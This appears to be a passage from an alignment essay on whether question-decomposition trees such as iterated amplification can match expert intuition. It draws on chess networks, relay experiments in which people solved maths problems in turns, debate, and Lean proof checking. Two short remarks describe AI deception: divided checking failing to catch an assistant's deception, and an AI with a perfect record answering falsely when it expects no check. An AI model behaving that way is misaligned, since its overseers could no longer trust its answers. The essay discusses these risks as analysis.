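| DeepMind's network | No | 2895 | People playing blitz on Lichess |
| DeepMind's network | No | 2299 | Programs in the researchers' tournament |

The last two ratings differ by almost 600 points even though they belong to the same network. A rating only compares a player with others in the same pool, so the table can't show exactly how much search is worth. In blitz, people also have little time to find the network's mistakes.

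*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Playing without search, the network won all five games against a person rated above 2100, but five games is a small sample and a player at that level is far below a grandmaster. "Without search" means only that the program doesn't explicitly try out moves. The network may still look ahead internally, and researchers have looked for signs of this in earlier Leela networks.

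The latest work, *Beyond Search-Imitation* from August 2026, tries to improve on imitation. It gives two reasons why a program that searches is an imperfect teacher for one that doesn't. The moves the teacher examines most often aren't always the ones most likely to win for a player that can't search, and the weaker student gets into positions that rarely occur in the teacher's games. The researchers therefore take a network trained by imitation and have it play against itself without search, rewarding good results, which pushes it beyond what it learned from the teacher.

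These networks support the first premise, since they show how much a large store of learned patterns can do by itself. But DeepMind's network learned its patterns from evaluations that Stockfish had computed by searching. So something that resembles pure intuition came from a long series of explicit steps. AlphaZero repeats this process, using search to improve on its network's first suggestions, training the network on the improved choices, and then searching again with the better network.

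Iterated amplification has the same structure, with people's subquestions in place of the search. This similarity is probably the best reason to hope that a tree could build up expertise that none of its members had at the start. However, every chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and these results correct the network's mistaken evaluations. Christiano and his colleagues want to use amplification where no such results exist. A mistaken judgment by the members could then pass uncorrected from one round to the next.

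Reasoning in words has done less well in chess. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in language. The best such model in its survey was OpenAI's o3, which won an exhibition between AI models in 2025. Much stronger language models have appeared since then, so this may have changed.

### Experiments with people

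In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* (2019), Shah describes a test in which people who know nothing about differential geometry, a branch of advanced mathematics, have to solve the last problem in a textbook on it. Each person gets only ten minutes, which is too little time to read the book.

Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans tried something easier in an experiment between September and November 2018, which they describe in *Solving math problems by relay*. They recruited 103 programmers to work on problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes to read the problem and the previous players' notes, make some progress, and hand over to someone new. The website could check the final answers automatically.

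The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so lack of time doesn't fully explain the result. But many problems got less than the average time, and only 25 of the 40 had more than five players.

The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code had a mistake that nobody found in ten minutes. On another problem, the players' answer was wrong by about 0.00000001.

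One participant recalled sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading ten pages of notes. Players made much better progress when an earlier player had left a task they could do without understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Such tasks were hard to find, because splitting a problem well often required understanding it better than a player could in ten minutes.

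Goldhaber and Evans draw only cautious conclusions. The players had little experience working this way and might have improved with practice, and there was no rigorous comparison with people working alone. A relay also differs from a tree, in which people solve separate subquestions at the same time.

Checking an answer may be easier to divide into parts than finding one. In an experiment published in 2020, Ought, a research organisation that studied decomposition, asked people to judge short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each person saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. They could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones by noticing implausible steps. But dividing the work doesn't always help with checking. In the 2026 experiment on an AI assistant's conversations, divided checking failed to detect deception.

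None of these experiments compares a tree with experts who learned from long feedback, so they don't test the argument from intuition directly. Chess would be a good subject for such a test. Researchers could divide a position among club players rated about 1600, have each answer one short question, and compare the resulting moves with those of masters. They could then repeat the test with players who see the whole board. If seeing the whole board made a large difference, dividing the position into small pieces would be a bigger problem than the players' lack of experience.

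### Answers that a tree can check

A tree of questions that can't produce the right answer may still be able to check it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell discuss debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. A good judge can follow arguments they could never have come up with. Irving and Askell warn that debate could also worsen a weak judge's biases, and they recommend testing it with people in place of the AI systems.

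Checking can work well in mathematics, where the program Lean can check every step of a proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, including a version for Lean. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain hard problems. Aaronson also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

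People can be sure that the proof is correct without knowing how the AI found this construction. They only have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, and Lean checks the rest one small step at a time. A finished proof works much like a question tree, even if no sequence of subquestions would have led anyone to it. When a solution can be checked this way, it matters much less whether a tree could reproduce Ramanujan's intuition.

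Christiano suggests that a tree of questions can sometimes use an intuition without a proof. The tree can include a subquestion about whether the person's earlier claims turned out to be true, and a good track record is a reason to believe the next claim. But an AI system whose record looks perfect might still give false answers when it predicts that no one will check them.

Most expert judgments can't be checked the way a proof in Lean can. Suppose the experienced nurse and the trainee in Klein's story had debated whether the premature baby was ill, in front of a judge who had never worked in a hospital. The trainee could have given a harmless explanation for each sign separately. To decide between them, the judge would need to know how often babies with all of these signs turn out to have an infection. An experienced nurse has a sense of this from the babies she has cared for, but the judge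 could look it up only if someone had recorded the signs and outcomes for many babies.
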